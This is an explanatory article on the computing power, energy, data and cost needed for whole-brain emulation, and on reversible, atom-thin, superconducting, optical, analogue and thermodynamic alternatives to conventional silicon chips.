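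Another is software. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045 because writing the software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, or some way of duplicating it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument step by step. The argument would apply to a computer made of any material, and it looks weaker now because developers built today's systems without understanding the brain in that detail.

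Ege Erdil co-wrote both the 200-fold estimate of silicon's ceiling and the study of how moving data limits large training runs. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil has argued elsewhere that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so software can't get far ahead of the supply of chips. This is a reason to expect a longer wait, but it concerns how many chips companies can build and how fast, rather than silicon's physical limits. Erdil's median also falls three years before 2043, when silicon would reach its ceiling on the slower trend in that 2023 paper.

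## How much computing power would an uploaded brain need?

Estimates of the computing power needed to run an uploaded human brain in real time range from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s or more, depending on how much biological detail the model must include. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough for AI that matches a brain's abilities without simulating its biology. Today's chips are fast enough for the lowest upload estimate, but nobody can yet collect the data the model would need.

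### Why copying a brain costs more than matching it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out what uploading would take and separated emulation from simulation. Suppose that a brain in state x receives inputs I and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation can have completely different internal states and rules, as long as the same inputs lead to the same outputs. An emulation has to use f itself to get from one state to the next, although the states can be relabelled.

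An emulation has to follow the rules of neurons, even if they run inefficiently on a GPU. AI developers can skip those rules and do the work directly, just as, in Byrnes's example, a program can do arithmetic without simulating the circuits of a pocket calculator.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it, so such a model can't give anyone digital immortality.

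Much of the appeal of uploading is that nobody would have to understand how the brain produces intelligence. In principle, engineers need only a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part affects its neighbours. But engineers who don't know which details matter can't safely leave any out, so an upload could need a great deal of computing power.

An emulation can't match a brain exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors grow until the emulation and the brain do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The random motion of molecules is part of that noise, which is a good reason to doubt that an emulation would have to track every molecule.

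### The levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain. For most levels, they estimated the computing power needed by multiplying the number of things to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, an exabyte 10¹⁸ and a zettabyte 10²¹.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory | Year when $1 million buys the speed |
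|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 terabytes | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | electrical state of small compartments in each neuron | 10²² | 10 petabytes | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | chemistry: concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 exabyte | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 10 exabytes | 2048–2093 |
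| 8 | states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100 exabytes | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1 zettabyte | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | every molecule | 10⁴³ | 310,000 zettabytes | 2111–2201 |

Levels 1 and 2 are cruder than these, and level 11 is a quantum model for which they gave no total. At level 5, the model divides each neuron's branches into short compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. The calculation is

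(10¹⁵ compartments) × (1,000 operations) × (10,000 updates per second) = 10²²

The spiking network has 10¹⁵ connections, each updated 1,000 times per second at 10 operations per update. That should come to 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the published figure of 10¹⁸ may be ten times too low.

The dates assume Moore's law continues unchanged. The earlier date in each pair extends the trend for supercomputers, whose speed per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years, and the later date extends the trend for ordinary computers, which took 6.4 years to improve as much. A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

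By 2023, $1 million should have bought about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on the fast trend and 10¹⁵ on the slow one. It actually bought 33 H100s, which together perform 3.3×10¹⁶ FLOP/s in FP16. Progress was therefore somewhat closer to the slow trend, and even this comparison overstates the H100's performance, because FP16 operations use 16-bit numbers while supercomputer rankings count operations on 64-bit numbers.

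Participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected the right level to be around level 5, but that level covers a wide range of models. The roadmap's 10¹⁵ compartments come to about 10,000 per neuron, while Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five per neuron may be enough in many situations. With five compartments in each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, the same formula gives only 4.3×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, although simulating the synapses would add to that.

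The figure for chemistry may also be too high. A faithful model may have to include neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that strongly affect behaviour, including sleep, feeding and bonding, but they act slowly. A model that updated the chemistry 10 times per second instead of 10,000 would need 10²² FLOP/s instead of 10²⁵.

### Power draw on silicon

The next table divides each estimate by the H100's efficiency and by Ho and colleagues' central estimate of silicon's limit, both in FP16.

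| Level | FLOP/s | H100s at top speed | Power at H100 efficiency | Power at silicon's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spikes | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 3.4 kW |
| 5, compartments | 10²² | 10 million | 7 GW | 34 MW |
| 6, chemistry | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 7 TW | 34 GW |
| 7, proteins | 10²⁶ | 100 billion | 70 TW | 340 GW |
| 8, protein states | 10²⁷ | 1 trillion | 700 TW | 3.4 TW |

Silicon's physical limits hardly matter for a spiking network, because a thousand H100s are already fast enough. They matter much more at level 5, where one emulation would need 7 GW with current chips but only 34 MW at silicon's limit. The largest data centre site in mid-2026 had 1.1 GW. If wires and voltages improve less than Ho and colleagues expect, as in the 22-fold case worked out earlier, one emulation would need about 330 MW.

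At level 6, silicon's physical limits become the main obstacle. Even on the best silicon, running one uploaded brain would take 34 GW, roughly the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom. Modeling every molecule in the brain would take the power output of about 90 suns.

The ceiling limits only how fast an emulation could run. At a thousandth of normal speed, the chemical model would need 34 MW, and a day of experience would take almost three years. Someone who only wanted to check that the model worked might accept that speed.

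### Why these figures are optimistic

The table counts only arithmetic, and neuron models also have to move a lot of data. A spiking network with 8 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections takes up 8×10¹⁵ bytes. If the program reads all of them 1,000 times a second, at the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues give for today's memory, it uses

(8×10¹⁸ bytes/s) × (8 bits per byte) × (5×10⁻¹² J per bit) ≈ 320 MW

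That is more than 400 times the power for the arithmetic. An event-driven program avoids most of this by reading a connection only when a spike arrives. Neurons in human recordings often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, so reading would take 0.16 to 1.3 MW. This is manageable, but still about 50 to 400 times the 3.4 kW in the table. Silicon would get near 3.4 kW only if engineers also made memory much more efficient or put it next to the arithmetic, as in some brain-like chips.

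Event-driven programs help less at level 5, because the voltages in the compartments change all the time. Reading 10¹⁶ bytes 10,000 times a second takes 4 GW, and writing the new values takes about the same. With today's memory, the emulation would therefore use about 8 GW even if the chip's arithmetic had reached silicon's limit.

The model also has to fit in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing 8 petabytes would take 100,000 of them, a hundred times as many as the arithmetic requires. Memory is also the tighter limit for smaller brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. One Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough for that but has only 288 gigabytes of memory.

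This reverses what Sandberg and Bostrom projected, which was that memory would become affordable no later than speed. Since then, the peak speed of hardware has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips.

FP16 may not be precise enough for a neuron's voltage, which changes by tiny amounts thousands of times a second. If power grows with multiplier size, which rises with the square of the number of bits, 32-bit arithmetic would raise the spiking network's power from 3.4 kW to about 14 kW, and 64-bit arithmetic would raise it to about 55 kW. The H100 also reaches its top speed only when multiplying grids of numbers. It is about 15 times slower on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which suits most neuron models better.

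Simulating the body and its surroundings would add little to the computing power needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a body would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that, so together they would need roughly one H100.

### Brain simulations so far

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain (2024) | 127,400 | 50 million | small enough for one GPU | — |
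| Mouse cortex (2025) | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | 32 times slower than life |
| Human-scale cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K supercomputer, 82,944 nodes | 578 times slower |
| Human-scale brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower |

**The fly** is the only animal in the table with a complete connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a spiking network with one adjustable number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. They tuned this number so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. They then compared 164 of the network's predictions with experiments, and 91% were correct.

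That is an impressive result for such a simple model, but its neurons are silent until stimulated. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and nearly all the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a fly model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. According to Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the project as a work in progress and a first step. Carboncopies responded that the field needs agreed criteria for success before anyone makes such claims.

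More demonstrations followed in September, when people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Researchers had recently published the complete connectome of a male fly, including the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the virtual flies did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model had been overtrained on one track of the game and hardly used its visual input. Others put a flexible, separately trained controller on top of the connectome, and this controller could handle most of the task by itself.

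**The mouse cortex** model is much more detailed. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes tree-shaped neurons divided into many compartments, with ions flowing through each. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) says the model covers 86 connected brain regions. Liarokapis (2025) reports in *Simulation of How Brain Works* that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

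The model simulates a cortex at rest and leaves out the roughly six-sevenths of the mouse's neurons that lie outside it. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections rather than copying a particular mouse, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex.

Fugaku can perform more than 4×10¹⁷ operations per second, according to GeekWire. If the simulation used the whole machine, running it in real time would take about 5×10⁸ FLOP/s per synapse, 50 times the roadmap's figure for level 5. At this rate, a human brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 5×10²² to 5×10²³ FLOP/s. Better software would probably reduce this, but this estimate suggests that 10²² is optimistic for a model with this much detail.

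The human-scale models mostly test whether computers can handle so many neurons. The cerebellum model, whose connections were drawn from statistical distributions, reproduced a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. Running it in real time would have required about 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse, compared with the roadmap's figure of 1,000 for a spiking network.

The whole-brain model, called the Digital Twin Brain, takes its wiring from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 mm wide. Each cube averages about two million neurons, and the scans show only how likely one cube is to connect to another. The model also has between a twentieth and half of the synapses in a real brain. After its builders fitted it to brain scans, its activity correlated at 0.75 with the real signal across the cortex. Many different brains could produce a similar signal, so the correlation is weak evidence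 that the model captures anything about one person.

### What holds uploading back

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold back large-scale emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit. The best evidence for their view comes from the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and any laptop can simulate a network of that size. Forty years later, models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviours, but nobody has emulated it faithfully.

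*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the problem into two largely independent parts: scanning the brain and turning the scan into a working model (functionalization).

Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contained about 16,000 cells, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. People had fully checked 104 of the cells when the map came out.

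At current speeds, scanning one human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. That would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, which large technology companies could store.

Software then traces each neuron through the slices, and people correct its mistakes. By one estimate, this checking would cost $1 billion or more for a mouse brain. At the same cost per neuron, it would cost over $1 trillion for a human brain. But costs are falling quickly. In a 2025 preprint, an AI system called PATHFINDER made checkers 84 times as productive on high-quality images, which would reduce the cost for a human brain to about $15 billion. The cost could be higher, since human neurons are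 larger than a mouse's and harder to trace.

An AI company can train a model once and copy it for everybody, but uploading requires a new scan for each person. Almost no one could afford that, even at $15 billion.

**Functionalization** may be harder, because a wiring map leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Mineault's examples of what is missing include the delay and exact strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Electron microscopes also show very little about which molecules are present. The wiring outside the head matters too. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a fly map published in June 2026 that adds the nervous system's links to the body, which earlier maps omitted.

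Researchers could work out the missing numbers by recording enough of a living brain. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain, at two measurements per second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes. In people, the best probes record about 100 neurons at a time during surgery. The number of neurons scientists can record at once has doubled roughly every five years. At that rate, getting from 100 neurons to the human brain's 86 billion would take almost 150 years, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent it altogether.

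The alternative is to predict how a neuron behaves from what it looks like. Some encouraging evidence comes from the mouse cortex, where the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. A method called expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and preserves markers for about 20 kinds of protein. Researchers could learn the relationship between structure and behaviour in flies and fish, where they can measure both, and then apply it to people. No one knows whether the relationship would hold in humans.

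The computing power a human emulation needs depends on which biological details matter, and experiments on small animals are the main way to find that out. If it needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, silicon is good enough and scanning is the bottleneck. If it needs 10²⁵, no silicon computer could run even a perfect scan at normal speed.

### What immortality adds

A scan is paid for once, but an emulation uses electricity for as long as it runs. At 10 cents per kWh, powering a spiking network would cost about $600,000 a year at the H100's efficiency and $3,000 at silicon's limit. For the compartment model, the figures are $6 billion and $30 million.

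A fund that earns 2% a year after inflation would need $150,000 to pay for $3,000 of electricity a year forever. If chips still cost ten times as much as the electricity they use over five years, replacing them every five years would raise the total to $33,000 a year and the fund to about $1.7 million. These figures leave out memory traffic, cooling, buildings and staff.

Silicon's physical limit matters more for living indefinitely as an upload than for creating the first one. Each new generation of chips reduces the energy needed to run an emulation until chips reach the limit, after which the energy needed stays the same. If everyone alive today were emulated as a spiking network on chips at that limit, the emulations would use about 28 TW, roughly one and a half times the world's total rate of energy use in 2021.

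Running an emulation slowly or pausing it could save money. A paused emulation is a file, and storing an 8-petabyte copy would cost $160,000 at an assumed $20 per terabyte of disk, plus replacement disks every few years. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about a week. Backups would protect against fires and software faults, but an emulation restored from one would lose everything it had experienced since the backup was made. Running each additional copy would cost as much as running the original, and whether any of the copies would be the same person is a separate question.

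Keeping the original scan would also be wise, because engineers could not scan the brain again. If the model turned out to omit something important, they could build a better one from the scan.

If each chip lasts ten years on average, a machine with 100,000 chips would lose one about every 53 minutes. Operators of large AI clusters already handle such failures by saving their work often and switching to spare chips, so these failures are more of an expense than a barrier.

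Learning is a bigger problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated computing needs from two kinds of model, neither of which includes the long-term changes in synapses that store memories. An emulation of either kind would have the person's old memories but never form new ones. Adding those changes would take more computing power and data, and small errors in the learning rules could build up over the years into a different personality. In one of the field's most advanced tests, models predict 30 seconds of activity in a young zebrafish. Testing a human-scale model over one year of simulated life would take the Digital Twin Brain's 14,012 GPUs between 65 and 119 years.

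## Could other kinds of computer go beyond silicon's limits?

Some other kinds of computer could in theory go well beyond silicon's limits, but none is close to replacing ordinary chips. Several of those nearest to use are silicon chips with a different design. Ho and colleagues' 200-fold limit applies to a digital chip that represents information with electric charge, keeps its memory separate from its logic and wastes the energy of every switch. Most of the candidates differ from that description in one of these ways.

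### Reversible computing

Reversible computing aims to recover the energy a chip normally loses each time it switches, and it can use ordinary silicon transistors.

An ordinary circuit connects a wire straight to the full supply voltage V. Charge rushes in and loses ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance, and a better transistor doesn't reduce this loss. In an adiabatic circuit, the supply voltage rises gradually and the wire keeps up with it. If the rise takes a time t, the current is CV/t. A current I flowing through a resistance R gives off heat at a rate of I²R, so the total is

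E = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply. Doubling t halves the heat.

Transistors also leak the whole time. Suppose a wire has a capacitance of 1 femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ F), its transistor has a resistance of 10,000 ohms, the supply is 0.7 V and the leakage is 1 nanoampere. Charging the wire suddenly loses 245 attojoules (1 aJ is 10⁻¹⁸ J). Charging it gradually loses much less:

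| Time to charge | Charging loss | Leakage | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 49 aJ | 0.07 aJ | 49 aJ | 5× |
| 1 ns | 4.9 aJ | 0.7 aJ | 5.6 aJ | 44× |
| 2.6 ns | 1.9 aJ | 1.8 aJ | 3.7 aJ | 66× |
| 10 ns | 0.5 aJ | 7 aJ | 7.5 aJ | 33× |

The best time is the one that makes the two losses equal. A full cycle also includes holding the voltage, lowering it and waiting. At 2.6 nanoseconds per stage, this circuit would therefore run at about 100 MHz, roughly 5% of the H100's clock speed.

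The logic has to be reversible too. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains that charge can return to the supply only along a conducting path, and the circuit can't provide one if it has erased the record of which wires are charged. Erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore wastes the full energy of a switch, which in the example is more than 80,000 times the Landauer limit. Reversibility therefore matters even for chips that are very far from that limit.

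Keeping every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes the solution that Charles Bennett of IBM found in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and runs it backwards to clear the intermediate results. This takes twice as long, but in 1989 Bennett showed that a little extra memory can remove much of the delay.

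A reversible chip at half speed loses half as much energy per operation, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two of these chips can do the work of one at full speed for half the power. As Quanta Magazine points out, this suits AI, because many chips can share the work. But steps that have to happen in order would take longer.

At the H100's 2023 price, replacing one chip with two running at half speed would cost an extra $30,000 and save only $1,500 of electricity over five years. Doing this is worthwhile only if a chip costs less than half as much as the electricity it uses, or if its owner can't get more power at any reasonable price. The second condition is more likely in the next few years.

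In August 2025, a test chip called Ice River used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The result comes from the chip's maker, the London start-up Vaire Computing. Three months earlier, Vaire had told Fortune (Kahn, 2025) that its components could halve the electricity that many computations need.

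Earlier circuits had larger reported energy savings. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) cites a measured fivefold saving for one family of adiabatic circuits and a simulated tenfold saving for another. Ice River's result is still an advance because the chip includes its own power supply, which has to produce the slowly changing voltage and recover the energy. Losses in the supply can cancel whatever the logic saves. Vaire concentrated on the power supply. Its co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic was "relatively simple and unoptimized" and consisted of shift registers and adders.

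*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a design that would recycle about 29/30 of the energy from one clock cycle to the next. That would be a 30-fold saving, compared with Ice River's factor of 1.4.

Long-run predictions are much higher. Frank and Edwards (2023) modelled future silicon processes in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* and got savings of up to about 400-fold over conventional circuits. But they found gains this large only when each chip was limited to about 0.01 watts, while an H100 draws up to 700 watts. With the transistors planned for 2022 at their normal voltage, the largest gain was 21-fold. The results were preliminary, and Michael Frank now works for Vaire.

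FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire also says it has a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible within 15 years. Thornton, however, thinks a general-purpose adiabatic processor is unlikely. He expects the technique to suit repetitive arithmetic controlled by conventional circuits, which roughly describes an AI chip. Engineers also lack design software and still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton wrote RENESIS to convert ordinary designs automatically.

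### Transistors with atom-thin channels

A thinner channel would let manufacturers shorten the gate without losing control of the current. Very thin silicon conducts poorly, but molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂) naturally forms sheets three atoms thick with no loose bonds on their surfaces, so electrons move fairly well through even a single sheet.

The earlier formula for the shortest workable gate depends on the square root of the channel's thickness. Replacing 5 nm of silicon with a 0.65 nm sheet, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the minimum from 10–12 nm to about 4 nm. Tunnelling would also be less of a problem, because an electron's effective mass in MoS₂ is about 0.5 times that of a free electron, compared with 0.19 times in the silicon example. With the same barrier, tunnelling would exceed heat-driven leakage at about 2.9 nm instead of 4.7 nm.

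These transistors would increase density and shorten the wires, but they would still need at least 60 millivolts for every tenfold change in current. That voltage limit accounts for most of silicon's remaining room for improvement.

The most industrial demonstration so far comes from ASML, TSMC and imec. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) reports that they built both types of transistor on one standard 300-millimetre wafer. The gate pitch was 50 nm, the same as in Intel's current process. The shortest channels were 28 nm, about twice as long as today's silicon gates. Ninety-four percent of the transistors worked, so if failures were independent, a circuit of 100 transistors would work about once in 500 tries.

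Shorter channels work in the laboratory. Evertiq's *Ny studie* (2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers and Stanford shrank atom-thin transistors to very small sizes without losing performance.

Whole computers made with 2D semiconductors are much further behind silicon. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) describes a Fudan University processor with 5,900 MoS₂ transistors. It added 25 to 1946 and then 53 to the result, running at 1,000 clock cycles per second. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had fewer than half as many transistors and ran about 740 times faster. In the Fudan team's tests, 99.92% of individual transistors worked, but only 7% of the 1,152-transistor registers did. If transistors had failed independently at that rate, about 40% of the registers would have worked, so something else went wrong in the larger circuits. The team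 blamed its laboratory's cleanroom and tools.

That processor used only one of the two types of transistor that CMOS needs. *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that used both types and reached 25 kHz. Each switching event took about 100 picojoules, around a million times the energy of a logical operation in a "5 nm" silicon transistor. Both machines had large transistors and slow wiring, so these figures reflect immature manufacturing rather than the material's limits.

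In July 2026 the Shanghai start-up Yuanjiwei opened a pilot production line for 2D chips. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* that the company expects to develop the equivalent of "5 nm" chips by 2029. TSMC was producing silicon chips of that class by 2020, so even if Yuanjiwei succeeds, it will be about nine years behind. Its main advantage would be that it doesn't need the most advanced printing machines, which US export controls keep out of China.

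**Carbon nanotubes** are tubes about a nanometre wide with walls one atom thick. They carry current very well, but about a third of the tubes in an ordinary batch behave like metal and can't switch off. In 2019 a group at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. Standard designs would have required tubes 99.999999% pure, but the group arranged its circuits so that 99.99% was enough. In 2024 a team at Peking University built a small AI processor from 3,000 nanotube transistors, whereas the H100 has 27 million times as many transistors.

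### Superconducting circuits

Superconductors carry current with no resistance, so a superconducting computer would lose almost no energy in its wires. Its switches are Josephson junctions, two pieces of superconductor with a thin insulating layer between them. When the current through a junction exceeds a threshold, the junction releases a voltage pulse of fixed size h/2e, about 2.07×10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds. A pulse can stand for 1 and no pulse for 0. Simple circuits of this type have run at hundreds of gigahertz.

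Switching once uses energy roughly equal to the threshold current times the size of the pulse. At 0.1 milliamperes that is 2×10⁻¹⁹ J, about 500 times less than a logical operation in a "5 nm" transistor. But the circuit has to stay at about 4 kelvin, and real refrigerators use several hundred joules to remove each joule at that temperature, which would cancel the whole advantage if the figure were 500.

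Superconducting computers therefore also need better switches. In 2020 researchers in Yokohama demonstrated a small processor that has over 20,000 junctions and changes its currents gradually, as an adiabatic circuit does. Each junction uses about 1.4×10⁻²¹ J. They estimated that, including cooling, the technology would use about 80 times less energy than "7 nm" silicon.

Memory may improve too. The bit that Amir describes takes about five times the Landauer limit to switch and stores data in a single tiny whirlpool of current. Including the energy used by the same refrigerator would reduce a million-fold advantage over today's chips to about 2,000-fold. That would still be a large gain, but the figure is for one bit, and a usable memory also needs circuits to find and read each bit among billions.

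Size is harder to fix than cooling. To hold one pulse at 0.1 milliamperes, a loop of wire needs an inductance of about 20 picohenries, which takes about 20 micrometres of ordinary superconducting wire. A square loop of that length covers 25 square micrometres, nearly 4,000 times the product of gate pitch and cell height in a "2 nm" silicon process. Some superconductors have a higher inductance and allow shorter loops, but nobody has made superconducting chips nearly as dense as silicon ones. If superconducting chips ever reach general use, data centres will probably have them first, because the helium refrigerator they need won't fit in a phone.

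### Computing with light

Optical computers would avoid the energy that electronic chips use to charge wires. To multiply, a device splits a beam of light in two, delays one half slightly and brings the halves back together. The delay determines how much of the light comes out, so a designer can choose the number that multiplies the input. A detector can then add up the light from many beams.

Multiplying numbers with light takes almost no energy, but converting them from electrical signals to light and back does take energy. If a device multiplies an n × n grid by a list of n numbers, it does n² multiplications with only about 2n conversions, so a larger device uses less energy per operation. Noise and lost light limit how large it can get. Optical parts are also big. They use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres, and many are tens of micrometres long. Light beams hardly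 affect each other, so memory and most decisions still need transistors.

In 2025 Lightmatter published results for an optical processor that ran standard AI programs, including a language model and one that played Atari games. By the company's figures, it performed 6.55×10¹³ 16-bit operations per second and drew about 80 watts in total. It therefore performed about 8×10¹¹ operations per joule, less than the 1.4×10¹² of the H100 from 2022.

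A team at Microsoft demonstrated a different optical machine the same year, with only 256 adjustable weights. The team projected that a large version could perform 5×10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per joule. Even if the projection is right, digital silicon could in principle catch up, because Ho and colleagues' limit for it, converted to 8 bits, is about 1.2×10¹⁵ operations per joule.

Optical links are much closer to wide use than optical processors. Data centres already connect their racks with optical fibre, and manufacturers are moving the parts that convert signals to light into the same package as the chip. Nvidia announced network switches of this kind in 2025 and said they would use 3.5 times less power. If switches use a tenth of a data centre's power, that would cut the total by 7%. The larger benefit may be speed. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, fast links across a whole cluster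 allowed training runs to grow 20 times larger before becoming inefficient.

### Analogue and brain-like chips

For text generation, today's chips spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory. An analogue chip can avoid this by doing arithmetic in the memory itself. It stores each parameter as the conductance G of a tiny device, where conductance measures how easily current flows. Applying a voltage V to the device produces a current G × V, so the device multiplies. The currents from all the devices in a column flow into one wire, which adds them:

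I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

The whole column computes its sum in one step, and the parameters stay where they are stored. But noise limits the precision of the answer, and the chip has to convert each sum back into digital form. Stored values can also drift, and rewriting them is slow. Analogue chips are therefore better suited to running a trained model than to training one.

In 2023, IBM published results from an analogue chip with 35 million devices that performed up to 1.24×10¹³ operations per joule. The researchers used five of these chips to run a speech recognition model with 45 million parameters. At 9 million parameters per chip, a language model with 100 billion parameters would need about 11,000 chips.

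Analogue computing is becoming more precise. In 2025 researchers at Peking University solved small systems of equations to 24-bit precision by combining a rough analogue answer with repeated analogue corrections. But they worked with grids of 16 × 16 numbers, and AI models use grids with thousands of rows and columns.

**Neuromorphic chips** imitate some features of the brain, usually with ordinary digital transistors. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many of the chips compute only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1,152 such chips that can hold 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel says it exceeds 1.5×10¹³ 8-bit operations per joule on some AI programs.

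Hala Point is interesting for mind uploading because a spiking network spends more energy on reading memory than on arithmetic. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so storing a whole brain would take about 780 to 7,800 of these machines, drawing 2 to 20 megawatts at full power. A large data centre could supply that much power, but the machines would not obviously be better than an efficient program on ordinary chips. Their advantage also disappears if most of the artificial neurons are active most of the time, as they are in most language models.

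| System | Format | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's optical processor | 16-bit | 8×10¹¹ |
| H100 | FP8 | 2.8×10¹² |
| IBM's analogue chip | analogue | 1.2×10¹³ |
| Hala Point | 8-bit | 1.5×10¹³ |
| AMD's MI455X | FP4 | 2.4×10¹³ |
| Microsoft's optical machine (projected) | 8-bit | 5×10¹⁴ |
| Digital silicon's estimated limit | 8-bit | 1.2×10¹⁵ |

These figures come from different programs, and most are the developers' own, so small differences mean little. Both IBM's chip and Hala Point compared well with the H100. Since then, ordinary chips have caught up, partly by switching to shorter number formats. Silicon overtook unconventional computers this way in the past, but shorter formats can't help for much longer.

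### Thermodynamic computers and living neurons

A **thermodynamic computer** uses random noise instead of suppressing it. Suppose a circuit has several connected parts with voltages x, and its energy is ½xᵀAx, where A is a matrix describing the connections. Heat makes the voltages fluctuate, and each pattern of voltages occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−energy/kT). The covariance of the voltages, which measures how they vary together, then equals kT × A⁻¹. By measuring the fluctuations for long enough, an engineer can estimate the inverse of A, which normally takes a lot of arithmetic to compute.

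The same approach can produce random samples, which some AI image generators need in large numbers. It could save much of the energy spent on making switches reliable. However, its answers are approximate, and making them more precise takes time because halving the error requires four times as many measurements.

The company Normal Computing demonstrated the idea with eight connected circuits on a board, which inverted 8 × 8 matrices. It has since made a chip, CN101, which ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) presents as the first of its kind. ARIA is a British government agency that funds such research. Normal's target is energy savings of up to 1,000-fold on suitable tasks such as random sampling, but most of what a language model does is not random sampling.

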